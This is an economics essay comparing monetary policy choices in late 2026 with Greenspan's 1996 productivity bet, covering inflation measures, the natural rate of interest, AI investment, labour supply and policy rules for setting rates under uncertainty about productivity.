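Greenspan had to decide whether American workers were already producing more than the statistics showed, whereas the Bank of Korea has to decide how soon companies and households will spend a windfall from high prices. Believing in a technological revolution does not help much with that decision. A Korean governor could be entirely right about AI's future and still need to raise rates, because the world's enthusiasm for AI creates the windfall.

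Greenspan inferred higher productivity from wide profit margins at a time when prices were rising slowly. This was his best evidence, but it would also mislead him in South Korea, because chip makers' profits can rise with chip prices. Suppose a chip maker has sales of $100 and pays its workers $30. If chip prices rise by 50%, its sales increase to $150 and wages fall from 30% to 20% of revenue, although each worker makes as many chips as before. An economist can correct for the higher prices, but can't infer anything about productivity from the profits alone.

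Import prices have also moved in the opposite direction from the 1990s. Falling computer prices were part of the Fed's good luck then, and they also helped countries that imported computers, even if their own firms were slow to use them well. In 2026 the price of AI hardware has been rising, so countries that import it pay more at first and have to wait for the productivity gains.

In one respect, many of these banks were better placed than the Fed to bet on productivity before the war. Inflation was then at or approaching target in most economies, with the United States and China the main exceptions, according to the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*. These banks had less excess inflation to correct, so the public had less reason to doubt them. The war has since removed much of that advantage, and the ECB still sees little productivity gain to bet on. It could face a choice closer to Greenspan's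 in a few years if European firms adopt AI quickly and their output per hour begins to rise before the statistics show it.

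## Whether 2026 resembles 1996 or 1999

Investors and companies in late 2026 expect at least as much from new technology as they did in 1999, and their spending is adding about as much to US growth. The economy otherwise resembles neither 1999 nor 1996. Inflation is well above the Fed's target and rising, and the labour force is shrinking. Measured productivity is growing faster than it appeared to be in 1996, but more slowly than in 1999.

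### The three dates compared

The figures for the 1990s are mostly the ones policymakers had at the time. A (p) marks provisional figures, which statisticians may still revise.

| | Autumn 1996 | 1999 | Late 2026 | In 2026, a reason for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core inflation | 2.8% (CPI), falling; the FOMC wanted less but had no numerical target | 2.1% (CPI); still no numerical target | 3.3% (PCE, p), rising; 1.3 points above target | Tightening |
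| Unemployment | 5.1%; staff put the natural rate at 5.5–6% | 4.2%; outside estimates of the natural rate were about 5% | 4.0% (p); policymakers consider 4.2% normal | Tightening, slightly |
| Policy rate | 5.25% | 5.5% at the end of the year | 3.75–4% | Neither, by itself |
| Real rate, using core inflation | About 2.5% | 3.4% | 0.6% (p) | Tightening, but less than it seems |
| Productivity growth as measured | Below 1% a year | Staff estimate of the trend rose from 2.25% to 3% | 2.1% over the year (p) | Waiting, weakly |
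| Investment in the new technology | Added less to growth than in 1999 | Added slightly more than 1 point to annual growth | Added about 1 point early in the year (p); data centres and related spending are 0.8% of GDP | Tightening |
| Share prices over the year | S&P 500 up 20% | S&P 500 up 20%, Nasdaq up 86% | S&P 500 up about 13% | Tightening, weakly |
| Oil, per barrel | About $22 | Rose from $12 to $26 | About $106 in October | Waiting, if the shock passes |
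| Import prices | Strong dollar took 0.4 points off inflation | Strong dollar took 1.2 points off inflation | Tariffs and dearer technology goods add to inflation | Waiting, if prices rise only once |
| Labour force over the year | Up about 1.2% | Up about 1.2% | Down about 0.6% (p) | Tightening |

Core PCE inflation reached a three-year high in October, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). But the inflation figures in the table come from two indexes. Core CPI inflation was 2.4% in August 2026, lower than in 1996. PCE inflation usually runs below CPI inflation, and on present figures core PCE inflation was no more than about 2% in 1996 or 1999. The Fed defines its target by the PCE index, so it has to bring down the 3.3% PCE rate. Someone who trusts the CPI more would see much less difference between the three dates.

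Investment in the two booms is hard to compare because companies now build data centres, while in the 1990s they bought computers, software and telephone networks for offices, shops and factories. No single category in the national accounts isolates both booms. Investment's contribution to growth is a better guide, and by that measure 2026 resembles 1999.

Share prices make 2026 look less like 1999. *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the S&P 500 stood at 7,694 in early November. Profits at the companies in the index had grown by more than 20% in a year, faster than share prices had recently risen. In 1999, investors bid up technology shares far faster than the companies' profits grew. Today's profits may be fragile, though, because much of chip makers' income comes from other AI companies' spending. If that spending stopped, profits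 and share prices would both fall.

### Real rates and the natural rate of interest

The real policy rate is almost two percentage points lower than in 1996, but the natural rate of interest has probably fallen too, so the gap probably overstates how much more lenient the Fed is now than it was under Greenspan. Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed blog, puts the global natural rate at about 3% in the early 1990s and finds that the American rate broadly followed it. Taylor assumed 2% in his formula, and the Fed governor Edward Gramlich used 4% in 2000.

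The St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC’s Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (2026) averages six estimates of r* for the end of 2025 and gets 1.43%. The estimates range from a little under 1% to a little over 3%. The median FOMC member expects a long-run policy rate of 3.1% with inflation at 2%, which implies an r* of 1.1%.

| | Real policy rate | r* | Real rate minus r* |
|---|---|---|---|
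| Autumn 1996 | 2.5% | 2% to 3% | −0.5 to +0.5 |
| End of 1999 | 3.4% | 2% to 4% | −0.6 to +1.4 |
| Late 2026 | 0.6% | 1.1% to 1.5% | −0.9 to −0.5 |

If r* was 3% in 1996 and is 1.1% now, policy is as loose now as it was when Greenspan held rates. If r* was 2% then and is 1.5% now, policy is 1.4 points looser now. So the Fed is probably stimulating the economy more than it did in 1996, but comparing the real rates directly exaggerates the difference.

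The range for 2026 includes Vasco Cúrdia's estimate of about 1.5% for the natural rate, r*, in the San Francisco Fed's *Assessing a Medium-Run Natural Rate of Interest* (2026). He averages a model's projections of r* over the next several years, giving most weight to the first five, so a spending boom that lasts a few years affects his measure more than it affects long-run estimates. He called policy "somewhat accommodative" in August, when the real rate was 0.5% to 0.75%. September's rate rise has barely changed the real rate because core inflation has also risen. Cúrdia stresses that his estimate is very uncertain. His data end in 2025 and so exclude this year's investment.

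Others conclude from the FOMC's projections that policy was already restrictive. *One neutral rate estimate suggests Fed's policy stance is accommodative, paper says* (2026), a Reuters article published by Kitco, notes that these projections put the August policy rate about half a point above neutral. That calculation uses a neutral rate of 3.1%, which is right only when inflation is 2%. With inflation at 3.3% and the same r* of 1.1%, the neutral policy rate is 4.4%, half a point above the present rate.

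Both calculations can be defended, because borrowers care about future inflation. A company that takes out a one-year loan in December 2026 will repay it from 2027 revenue. The median FOMC member expects inflation of 2.3% that year. If the company expects the same, a policy rate of about 3.9% is about 1.6% in real terms, slightly above most estimates of r*. So policy is loose only if inflation stays near 3%.

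### Goolsbee's distinction between surprise and expectation

Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, argues that the comparison matters for interest rates. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* summarises the Fed's decision as whether the present is more like 1995, when few people had noticed the productivity surge, or 1999, when everyone was celebrating it. A surprise gain lowers costs before anyone has spent the proceeds, so rates can fall. When people expect the gain, they spend and invest before it arrives, and rates have to rise.

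Goolsbee reached this view gradually. In *Remarks on Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy* (2025), he described the Fed's restraint in the 1990s as a success and mentioned early spending as a risk. In February 2026 he still thought several rate cuts might be appropriate by the end of the year if inflation fell, according to Reuters' *Fed's Goolsbee* (2026), though he considered it risky to cut in anticipation of productivity growth. By late May, Reuters reported, he was warning that greater hype might require higher rates and that an oil shock made the problem worse. Expensive oil reduces what the economy can supply while expectations of AI raise demand.

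The history fits his distinction only roughly. Inflation fell short of forecasts from 1996 to 1998, as it should after a surprise. But investors were already optimistic in 1996, and that December Greenspan asked in a speech how anyone would know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset prices too high. Expectations built up over several years, and inflation stayed low for most of that time.

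People clearly expect productivity gains now. The Chicago Fed cites a survey in which the median economist, technology specialist and member of the public each expected AI to raise productivity growth significantly within ten years. Early in 1996, by contrast, few forecasters expected productivity growth to pick up.

These expectations are clearly making companies spend, but their effect on households is unclear. Business investment grew at a rate of about 10% in the third quarter. Inflation-adjusted consumer spending fell slightly in October, even though disposable income rose 0.8%. One month proves little, and part of the rise in income came from a one-off Medicare rebate, but many people may also doubt that AI will make them richer.

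The Chicago Fed's simulations cannot settle whether 2026 resembles 1996 or 1999. Their results hold even when 99% of households can neither borrow nor save, because the other 1% then determine the natural rate. The simulations therefore show how the natural rate behaves in the model, but provide very little evidence about how much spending people would bring forward in a real economy.

The simulations also assume that the expected gains arrive. If they don't, the spending may collapse even if the Fed doesn't raise rates. Goolsbee drew this lesson from 2001 in his 2025 speech, saying that the internet's productivity gains were real but that companies had invested too much in anticipation of them. His argument supports higher rates while the boom lasts and quick cuts if investors lose confidence. By September 2026 he thought the economy was "inching toward dangers of overheat" (quoted in Rawat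 2026, *Fed’s Goolsbee Warns AI Data Center Boom Could Overheat US Economy*).

### Furman's reading of the 1990s

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks people who cite Greenspan to argue for rate cuts have the history largely wrong. In a February column for the Financial Times, *The real Greenspan lesson for Warsh on inflation*, Furman (2026) points out that Greenspan credited productivity with slowing inflation in a May 1999 speech, and that the Fed raised rates a month later.

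He is right about the rate rises but overstates them when he describes the Fed as tightening "aggressively during the late 1990s". The rises of 1999 only reversed the cuts of 1998.

Furman also argues that inflation was becoming a problem. Core PCE inflation rose by roughly half a point in the year after Greenspan's speech and, he says, kept climbing at a similar pace until the 2001 recession was well under way. Core CPI inflation rose more slowly, by about 0.3 points a year. Both measures started from a low level, so the increase did limited harm. A half-point rise today would take core inflation from 3.3% to 3.8%. The comparison is more worrying now than when Furman made it, because inflation was then close to 3%.

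The productivity comparison is the part of his case that has held up least well. He contrasted growth of 1.9% over the previous year with 3.9% in the year before Greenspan's speech. The 1.9% was still provisional, while the 3.9% is probably a revised figure, since the Fed's staff estimated trend growth at no more than 3% in 1999. Within weeks, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reduced its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 without changing output, which raised estimated productivity growth in both years.

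The revision only narrowed the gap. Productivity grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Furman's main point still holds, because investors are paying for a much larger improvement.

He said the Fed might have good reason to cut rates in 2026, but that the reason was more likely to be bad news, such as a weakening labour market, than a productivity boom. The September rise fits his warning that a boom may require higher rates, but it does not confirm his theory, because oil and tariffs contributed to the rise.

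### Musalem on gains that are only promised

In his May speech, Alberto Musalem distinguished the productivity growth that has already happened from the growth people hope for. His staff had estimated a 25% probability that the US economy was in a period of high productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026. Their method assumes that productivity growth alternates between fast and slow periods and calculates which kind the recent figures fit better. Musalem wanted stronger evidence of high productivity growth before basing interest rates on it.

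The probability has likely risen since, because productivity growth picked up from an annual rate of 0.8% in the first quarter to 2.1% in the second and 3.6% in the third. The method is a sensible test of the published data, but it cannot rule out gains that those data miss. In the autumn of 1996, when the published figures showed growth of less than 1% a year, it would very likely have given a low probability too, although productivity growth had already begun to pick up.

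Part of Musalem's reasoning also supports lower rates. He thinks the recovery in productivity since the pandemic came from automation and extra equipment, and is therefore less likely to last. In his textbook model, a temporary gain allows lower rates, and only the promised gains from AI call for higher ones. He answers that inflation was well above target, so the cost savings were evidently too weak to offset everything pushing prices up.

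He also rejects the idea that lower rates would reduce inflation by financing more AI investment. This would work only if the technology delivered the expected gains and the Fed's rate much affected how fast companies invested in it. If investors came to doubt that inflation would return to 2%, they would demand higher long-term interest rates, and a low policy rate could make investment more expensive.

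Musalem points to several forces besides technology that helped hold inflation down in the 1990s: a shrinking budget deficit, lower defence spending after the Cold War, expanding trade and migration, and a recession in Asia that cut commodity prices. He says these forces are now absent or working in the opposite direction. A central banker who copied Greenspan's decision today would therefore have much less help in holding inflation down.

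He thinks the 1970s are also a warning. The Fed overestimated productivity growth in that decade and blamed inflation on oil, and it took a severe recession to bring inflation back under control. The resemblance is partial, since productivity growth was slowing in the 1970s and has recently been speeding up. But the combination of an oil shock and optimistic assumptions about capacity is closer to 2026 than anything the Fed faced in 1996.

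### Are the official figures missing AI's gains?

The opposing case starts with Greenspan, who succeeded by distrusting the data. *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that he understood that economic statistics are backward-looking, and that a more cautious Fed could have needlessly choked off growth. The Atlantic Council's *The Greenspan legacy* argues, however, that similar patience now could repeat the Fed's mistake of 2021, after which inflation reached 9.1%.

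Some recent figures support the optimists. In the third quarter, output per hour rose 3.6% and unit labour costs fell 0.7%, both at annual rates, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Statisticians have since revised economic growth in that quarter up to 4.3%, so they may raise the productivity figure too.

Musalem cites research by St. Louis Fed economists that found productivity rising in occupations where AI use had become more common. Goolsbee's staff ranked 63 industries by how much their productivity growth had improved since the pandemic, and seven or eight of the top ten made heavy use of technology or AI. The data ended in 2024, when few companies had adopted AI widely, so other technology probably explains much of that pattern.

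A single quarter's productivity figure means little. Growth over the last four quarters was roughly 1.6%, 0.8%, 2.1% and 3.6%, which averages about 2%. Since late 2019 productivity has grown by 2.1% a year, the same as its average since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). That is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, but it is not a boom by historical standards.

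Hidden gains are most plausible where companies are reorganising. Suppose a firm with 100 employees assigns five of them to rebuild its procedures around AI. The national accounts do not count the new procedures as output, so measured productivity falls by 5%, although those five people are producing something valuable. If the share of working hours spent on such projects across the economy rose from zero to 1% over two years, measured productivity growth would be about half a percentage point too low in each year. The growth figures would be right again once the share stopped rising.

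But this kind of error gives the Fed little reason to lower rates now. The five employees are busy, and nobody can buy the procedures they are writing. True output is higher than the statistics show, but so is the demand on workers. The extra capacity to make things for customers comes after the reorganisation. This weakens the objection that Musalem's approach would hold back an economy with room to grow.

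Greenspan's own test does not reveal missing productivity in 2026 either, because it depended on pay rising faster than prices while profit margins widened, and pay is now rising more slowly than prices. Hourly wages rose 3% over the past year, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*.

Suppose a company has $100 of sales and pays $70 in wages. If its prices rise by 3.3%, pay rises by 3% and each worker produces no more than before, wages fall from 70% to 69.8% of sales. If productivity also grows at the official 2.1%, the company needs fewer hours for the same output, and its wage bill is $70.60, or 68.4% of its $103.30 of sales. That leaves $2.70 more than before to cover higher costs for parts, energy and tariffs or to keep as profit. The official figures would therefore lead one to expect wide margins. Hidden productivity would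 be needed to explain them only if those other costs had risen by more than $2.70.

In 1996 Greenspan could also point to industries whose official figures were absurd, such as law firms that supposedly became less productive every year. The case for hidden gains in 2026 still needs evidence of that kind. Such evidence may exist, since statisticians find it as hard as ever to measure the quality of legal advice or medical care. But, as in 1996, a measurement error would justify lower rates only if it had grown, in this case since companies began using AI.

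### Inflation and the supply of workers

Inflation is the difference from the 1990s that most affects the appropriate interest rate. With core PCE inflation at 3.3%, an r* of 1.1% and unemployment 0.2 points below normal, the Taylor rule gives 5.25%. The present rate of about 3.9% would be right only if the economy's capacity were about 2.7% larger than estimates based on unemployment. AI would have had to add roughly 0.7 points a year to capacity since the end of 2022, without changing r*, to account for that difference.

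With core CPI inflation of 2.4%, the same rule gives 3.9%, the Fed's current rate. The Fed can find out now which prices cause the gap between the two indexes, but it may need years to learn how much AI has added to capacity.

The direction of inflation also affects how much harm a mistake would do. In 1996 core inflation was falling, so if Greenspan had been wrong about productivity, the first sign would have been that inflation stopped falling. If the Fed waits now and is wrong, it will add to inflation that is already rising and has been above target for more than five years.

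The supply of workers is the other big change. An economy's capacity grows at roughly the growth rate of its labour supply plus that of its productivity. In 1999, labour force growth of 1.2% and trend productivity growth of 2.25% to 3% implied capacity growth of about 3.5% to 4%. In 2026, a labour force shrinking by 0.6% and productivity growth of 2.1% imply only 1.5%. Even with the 2.5% productivity growth that the Chicago Fed reports for the years since 2023, capacity would grow by about 2% a year. These estimates are rough because the productivity figures exclude farms and government, but the difference is too large to be a measurement error.

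AI could raise productivity considerably and still only make up for missing workers. In the late 1990s, by Greenspan's account, imports and additional workers, many of them immigrants, met the demand that productivity could not. Tariffs now make many imports more expensive, and in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker describes net immigration as near zero. Fewer immigrants also means fewer customers, which lowers demand somewhat, but the demand for data centres does not depend on immigration.

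A shrinking labour force makes the employment figures hard to interpret. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although economists had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell because people left the labour force. Rainey quotes one economist who called the report "awesomely strong", since almost everyone who wanted a job had one, and another who called it "shockingly weak". Baker calculates that employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over three months, which he thinks is enough to keep unemployment steady when so few immigrants arrive.

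Wages are growing at their slowest pace in more than five years, and more slowly than prices. If employers were competing hard for scarce workers, wages should be accelerating, as they were in September 1996. Slow wage growth therefore supports the more cautious view of demand. It is the best evidence in 2026 for waiting, and it does not depend on any forecast about AI.

If pay keeps growing by 3% and productivity by 2%, unit labour costs will rise by only about 1% a year. Core inflation should then fall once the effects of tariffs and oil fade, unless strong demand lets companies keep raising prices faster than their costs rise. If the Fed saw inflation falling in 2027 with unemployment still near 4%, it would face a choice much closer to Greenspan's in 1996.

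## Ways to set rates when productivity is uncertain

In 1996 Greenspan correctly believed that the US economy could produce more than the statistics showed. The Fed had mistakenly held a similar belief in the 1970s. Productivity growth had fallen from about 3% a year to about 1.5%, but official estimates of capacity took most of the decade to reflect the slowdown. The Fed kept interest rates low to use spare capacity, much of which did not exist. Economists have since proposed several ways of setting rates that should do less harm when such estimates are wrong.

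### The missing capacity of the 1970s

In *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (2000), Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, compared the figures for output, prices and potential output that the government published each quarter from late 1968 to 1979 with those available in 1999. The official estimates published at the time overstated slack throughout, by about two percentage points of output in 1969 and by more than ten in 1975. Under the Taylor rule, these errors make the interest rate one percentage point too low in 1969 and more than five points too low in 1975.

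Much of the error came from overestimates of potential output. In 1970 the president's Council of Economic Advisers assumed that potential output was growing by 4.3% a year, because actual output had grown by 4.2% a year in the 1950s and 1960s. The Council lowered its figure to 4% in 1974 and reached 3% only in 1979. Assuming growth of 4.3% when the true rate is 3% makes the estimate of potential output about 6.5% too high after five years. The Council also put the natural rate of unemployment at 4% at the start of the decade, whereas later estimates put it at about 6%. Economists at the time reckoned that each point of unemployment corresponded to about 3% of output, so this mistake could have made potential output look 6% too large. The two mistakes overlap, so their effects cannot simply be added together.

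Statisticians had also underestimated how much the economy was producing, especially after the recessions of 1970 and 1974. Orphanides attributes as much as five points of the 1975 error to these underestimates.

Estimates of potential output influenced the FOMC's decisions. At its August 1970 meeting, inflation was still above 4%, and members were at one point evenly split over whether to ease policy further. One governor argued for easing because the staff's forecast implied that output would be 5.5% to 6% below potential by mid-1971, which he called unsatisfactory as a policy goal. The committee eased. The output forecast proved quite accurate by the figures of the time, but the estimate of potential output was far too high.

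Few outsiders could have corrected the FOMC. Peter Clark, who worked on the major revision of the official estimates in 1976, later wrote that researchers between 1964 and 1974 had disagreed about methods but very little about the results. The Council began to reconsider the estimates only after inflation jumped in 1973 while unemployment was well above 4%.

### How much of the inflation the error explains

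Orphanides put the data available in the 1970s into the Taylor rule and got interest rates close to the ones the Fed had set. John Taylor had argued that his rule would have kept the Fed from causing that decade's inflation, but he had used revised data that nobody had at the time.

The Taylor rule also shows how much inflation such a mistake can cause if it lasts. Suppose a central bank permanently believes that output is 6% below potential when it is actually at potential. The rule then takes three percentage points off the interest rate. Inflation rises until it is six points above target, or 8% for a bank aiming for 2%. At that level, the rule's response to inflation adds back the three points.

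Orphanides (2002), in *Monetary-Policy Rules and the Great Inflation*, reached a similar figure using Fed staff forecasts prepared for FOMC meetings. The inflation forecasts were about one percentage point too low on average, and a simple real-time estimate of the natural rate of unemployment was more than one point too low. In the version of the rule he used, each one-point error has the same effect as raising the inflation target by three points, so together they would turn a 2% target into about 8%. But the errors probably had a common cause, since a forecaster who overestimates slack in the economy will also predict too little inflation.

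Other economists blame the Great Inflation, which lasted from about 1965 to the early 1980s, on the Fed responding too weakly to inflation, confusing nominal interest rates with real ones, or trying to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, Powell (2018), then chair of the Fed, noted that nobody disputes that policymakers misjudged the natural rate. Economists disagree about what else mattered. Powell cites simulations in which the misjudgement alone could have produced something like the Great Inflation, but these don't show that it was the only cause.

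How much inflation rises when a central bank misjudges the natural rates of unemployment and interest depends heavily on how it uses its estimates. Orphanides and Williams (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates*, simulated an economy in which both rates rise by 1.5 percentage points and the central bank notices only slowly. Its estimates are at worst about one point too low. Under the Taylor rule, inflation peaks three points above target. Under a rule that would be best if the bank knew the natural rates, and which responds much more strongly to unemployment, inflation peaks almost seven points above target.

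The official estimates may also overstate how much spare capacity policymakers thought the economy had. In 1970 Robert Hall wrote that most economists put full-employment unemployment between 4% and 5%, above the Council's figure. In 1976 the Fed kept its rate about two points higher than the Taylor rule gave with official data, as if it already believed the official estimate of potential output was four points too high. The Council lowered its estimate by that amount in January 1977.

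In *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation* (2009), Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell used research on the natural rate published in the 1970s to examine whether a Taylor rule with a 2% inflation target describes the Fed's policy in that decade. If it does, they point out, the rule is a doubtful guide for later central banks, because it produced the Great Inflation. Economists have now established the size of the measurement error, but they still don't know how much of the inflation it caused.

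### Smaller steps

In 1967 the economist William Brainard showed why a policymaker who is unsure what a tool will do should use it less. Suppose a central bank wants to remove an output gap of 1%. It expects a one-point rise in its rate to lower output by *b* per cent, but the true effect could be larger or smaller, with a standard deviation of σ. If the bank wants to keep the average squared gap as small as possible, its best response is:

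**rise in the rate = b ÷ (b² + σ²) × output gap**

With *b* equal to 1 and σ equal to 0.5, the best rise is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8 points, instead of the full point that would be right if the bank knew the effect exactly. A full-point rise closes the gap on average, but uncertainty about its effect leaves an average squared error of 0.25. The smaller rise leaves an average gap of 0.2 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the squared error, but it reduces the part due to uncertainty to 0.16, for a total of 0.20.

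This argument applies when the bank is unsure what interest rates do. If it knows the effect of its rate but is unsure how large the gap is, it should respond in full to its best estimate of the gap. It should be cautious earlier, when it forms that estimate. Suppose early indicators suggest that AI has added 2% to capacity, and that half of the gain in such readings usually turns out to be noise. The best estimate is then 1%, and the Taylor rule lowers the rate by 0.5 percentage points instead of 1.

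Money and Banking extends Brainard's reasoning to uncertainty about economic conditions, because a central bank that responds fully to an unreliable reading is partly responding to noise. That is a good reason to discount claims about AI and capacity, but not to respond less to inflation, which statisticians measure fairly well. A central bank that shrinks all its responses by the same proportion because it cannot measure productivity will react too slowly when inflation rises.

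Brainard's formula gives the size of the response but no reason to spread it over many meetings. In the example, the bank raises its rate by 0.8 points immediately. A series of quarter-point steps needs another justification, such as the chance to learn between meetings.

Powell compares Brainard's principle to starting with a smaller dose of an unfamiliar medicine, but he names two situations in which doing too little is the greater danger. One is a financial crisis or a long period with interest rates near zero. The other is a rise in the inflation people expect in the years ahead, because a weak first response could raise those expectations further.

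For the second exception he cites the economist Ulf Söderström, who found in 2002 that a central bank may need to act more strongly when it is unsure how persistent inflation is. Suppose inflation is one point above target. If the bank knows that three quarters of the excess will remain next year, the squared miss will then be 0.56. If it thinks that either half or all of the excess will remain, with equal probability, the average is still three quarters, but the average squared miss is 0.63. Squaring gives larger misses more weight, so the bank does better to remove more of the inflation at once. When a central bank does not know whether the effects of oil, tariffs and chip prices will fade, this reasoning can outweigh Brainard's.

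### Rules that ignore the level of capacity

A central bank could instead stop using estimates of the output gap, which can mislead it. *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, by Orphanides and Simon van Norden, found that later revisions to these estimates were about as large as the gap itself. Revisions to the published data played an important part, but the main cause was that the trend in output is hard to estimate for the most recent period. Methods that also used inflation did no better.

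Orphanides and Williams propose what economists call a difference rule, which gives the change in the interest rate instead of its level. A simplified version, applied each quarter, is:

**change in rate = 0.5 × (inflation − 2) − 0.5 × change in unemployment**

The formula contains neither r* nor the natural rate of unemployment. If inflation is at 2% and unemployment is steady, the interest rate doesn't change. If inflation stays above 2%, the interest rate keeps rising until inflation comes down.

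The mistake of the 1970s shows the difference. Suppose the central bank believes the natural rate of unemployment is 4% when it is really 6%. Unemployment is steady at 6% and r* is 2%. The Taylor-type rule in this example lowers the interest rate by one point for each point that unemployment is above the natural rate.

| | Taylor-type rule, correct natural rate | Taylor-type rule, mistaken natural rate | Difference rule, starting at 4% |
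|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation is 2% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Inflation has been 3% for one quarter | 5.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Inflation has been 3% for four quarters | 5.5% | 3.5% | 6% |

With inflation at 2%, the mistaken bank sets a real interest rate of zero, two percentage points below r*, which pushes inflation up. Its rule returns the real rate to 2% only when inflation has reached 6%. A bank using the difference rule doesn't make this initial mistake, and if inflation rises for some other reason, it keeps raising rates.

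Orphanides and Williams tested their rule in three small models of the US economy. They scored each policy by how much inflation, unemployment and interest rates varied, with lower scores better. The table compares the difference rule with a more elaborate rule that would be best if the central bank knew the natural rates exactly. In their baseline case, the bank's estimates are typically wrong by about 0.7 percentage points for the natural rate of unemployment and 1.4 points for r*.

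| Model | Difference rule, whatever the errors | Elaborate rule, no errors | Elaborate rule, baseline errors | Elaborate rule, errors three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People look both ahead and back | 1.46 | 1.23 | 4.71 | 32.58 |
| People look mainly ahead | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1.56 |
| People base expectations on the past | 5.13 | 2.19 | 2.53 | 5.24 |

In the first model, a bank that wrongly assumes it knows the natural rates does far worse than one that wrongly assumes it doesn't. Orphanides and Williams therefore recommend acting as though the estimates are less reliable than they seem, though the bank can still give them some weight. A compromise rule designed for baseline errors responds to the unemployment gap only about an eighth as strongly as the elaborate rule. Its score in the first model stays between 1.40 and 1.71 even when the errors are three times as large.

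The last row of the table is the main reason to doubt the difference rule. If people form their expectations from past inflation, the rule does more than twice as badly as the elaborate rule when there are no errors, and it does better only when the errors are very large. It works well in the other models partly because people expect each rate change to last, so long-term interest rates respond more and a small change by the central bank has a large effect.

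In her comment on Orphanides and Williams, printed with their paper, Janet Yellen said the rule reminded her of the winter of 1994–95, when her FOMC colleagues alarmed her by wanting to keep raising rates until they saw the economy slow. Because rate rises take a long time to work, the committee could easily have raised rates too far. The Taylor rule helped her argue for stopping because it gave a definite level, around 6%. Signs of a slowdown appeared when the rate reached 6%, while markets had expected it to go to about 8%.

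Yellen also objected to the claim that Orphanides and Williams's rule would have suited the 1990s. In their simulation of a 1.5-point fall in the natural rate of unemployment, the elaborate rule lowered inflation by almost six points, while their own rule came much closer to the real outcome of low unemployment and stable prices. But Yellen calculated that their rule, applied to the actual data, would have pushed the federal funds rate above 10% by 1996. The version they prefer for their first model raises the rate by almost six points for each one-point fall in unemployment, compared with half a point in the simplified version. She conceded that the calculation was a little unfair, since the economy would have responded to the higher rates.

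Her objection matters for AI because a productivity boom can lower unemployment without causing inflation. A difference rule treats every fall in unemployment as a reason to tighten, even when the natural rate of unemployment is falling too. If the bank then raises its rate too much, the rule corrects the mistake only after inflation has dropped below target or unemployment has risen.

Some versions of the rule use output growth instead of unemployment, which brings back a milder form of the original problem. The bank then has to compare actual growth with the growth of potential output, and Money and Banking points out that it will still make errors when the trend changes. Suppose AI raises potential growth by one point a year and the bank misses this. With weights of 0.5 on both inflation and growth, its rule keeps raising the interest rate until inflation has fallen to 1%, one point below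 target. That shortfall is limited, whereas an error in the level of potential output would keep growing.

### Waiting for inflation to rise

Greenspan's FOMC used no such formula. Powell summarises its approach from 1996 onwards as waiting one more meeting, then starting to tighten if the signs of inflation became clearer. Members kept expecting such signs, but core PCE inflation fell from 1.8% to 1.3% over the two years from the third quarter of 1996. By later estimates, the labour market still had some slack in 1996 and early 1997, so inflation would have been a better guide to capacity than the staff's estimate, which was wrong.

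Under this method, the central bank watches inflation to judge whether the economy is overheating. It does not have to decide whether productivity has improved, because inflation will not rise if the economy has enough capacity. If the bank is wrong, inflation builds up before the bank responds, and the size of that increase depends on what people expect.

The harm from mistakenly waiting to raise rates depends on what firms and workers expect inflation to do. Suppose output is 1% above potential for a year and this adds half a point to inflation. If they are confident that inflation will return to 2%, it rises to 2.5% and falls back once the central bank has closed the gap, so the mistake does little harm. If they expect inflation to match last year's, it stays at 2.5% after the gap has closed, and the bank has to raise unemployment by holding output 1% below potential for a year to get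 back to 2%.

Powell thinks policymakers in the 1990s were just beginning to realise how much better anchored inflation expectations had become since the 1970s, meaning that they moved less when inflation did. He also warns that anchoring makes inflation a weaker signal, because prices respond less when the economy overheats. Before the recessions of 2001 and 2008, the dangerous excesses appeared mainly in financial markets. A central bank that waited for consumer prices to rise before acting could therefore miss an AI investment bubble.

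A central bank also cannot assume that paying more attention to inflation and less to unemployment is always better. In Fed staff simulations that Powell cites, this standard advice can fail when inflation barely responds to unemployment. Policymakers then cannot learn much from inflation about whether the economy has spare capacity.

Laurence Meyer, the governor who had doubted Greenspan's New Economy, later proposed a rule with Eric Swanson and Volker Wieland for central banks unsure of the natural rate of unemployment. Under their rule, the bank responds little to changes in unemployment within the range of plausible estimates, but strongly once unemployment falls below that range. If plausible estimates run from 4% to 5%, a fall from 4.8% to 4.5% would call for little response, but a fall from 4% to 3.7% would call for a rate rise even without higher inflation. The bank still has to choose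 the range, but it no longer has to rely on a single number. By Meyer's account, the Fed crossed such a threshold in mid-1999.

Waiting for inflation to rise before raising rates would not have kept rates unchanged in the autumn of 2026, because inflation had already risen. Anyone who still wanted to wait had to forecast that the rise would pass, but the method was meant to avoid forecasts.

### Planning for several productivity paths

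Another approach is to consider what policy rate each of several possible outcomes would require. In *Monetary Policy and Productivity*, Paulson (2026) paired the low, medium and high productivity paths described earlier with long-run policy rates of about 2.5%, 3.1% and 3.5%. She took these rates from FOMC members' projections. The lowest is the median from before the pandemic, the middle one is the median in March 2026, and the highest is the top of the range after dropping the three highest and three lowest projections. The rates show where policymakers disagree, but they are not independent estimates of what AI will do.

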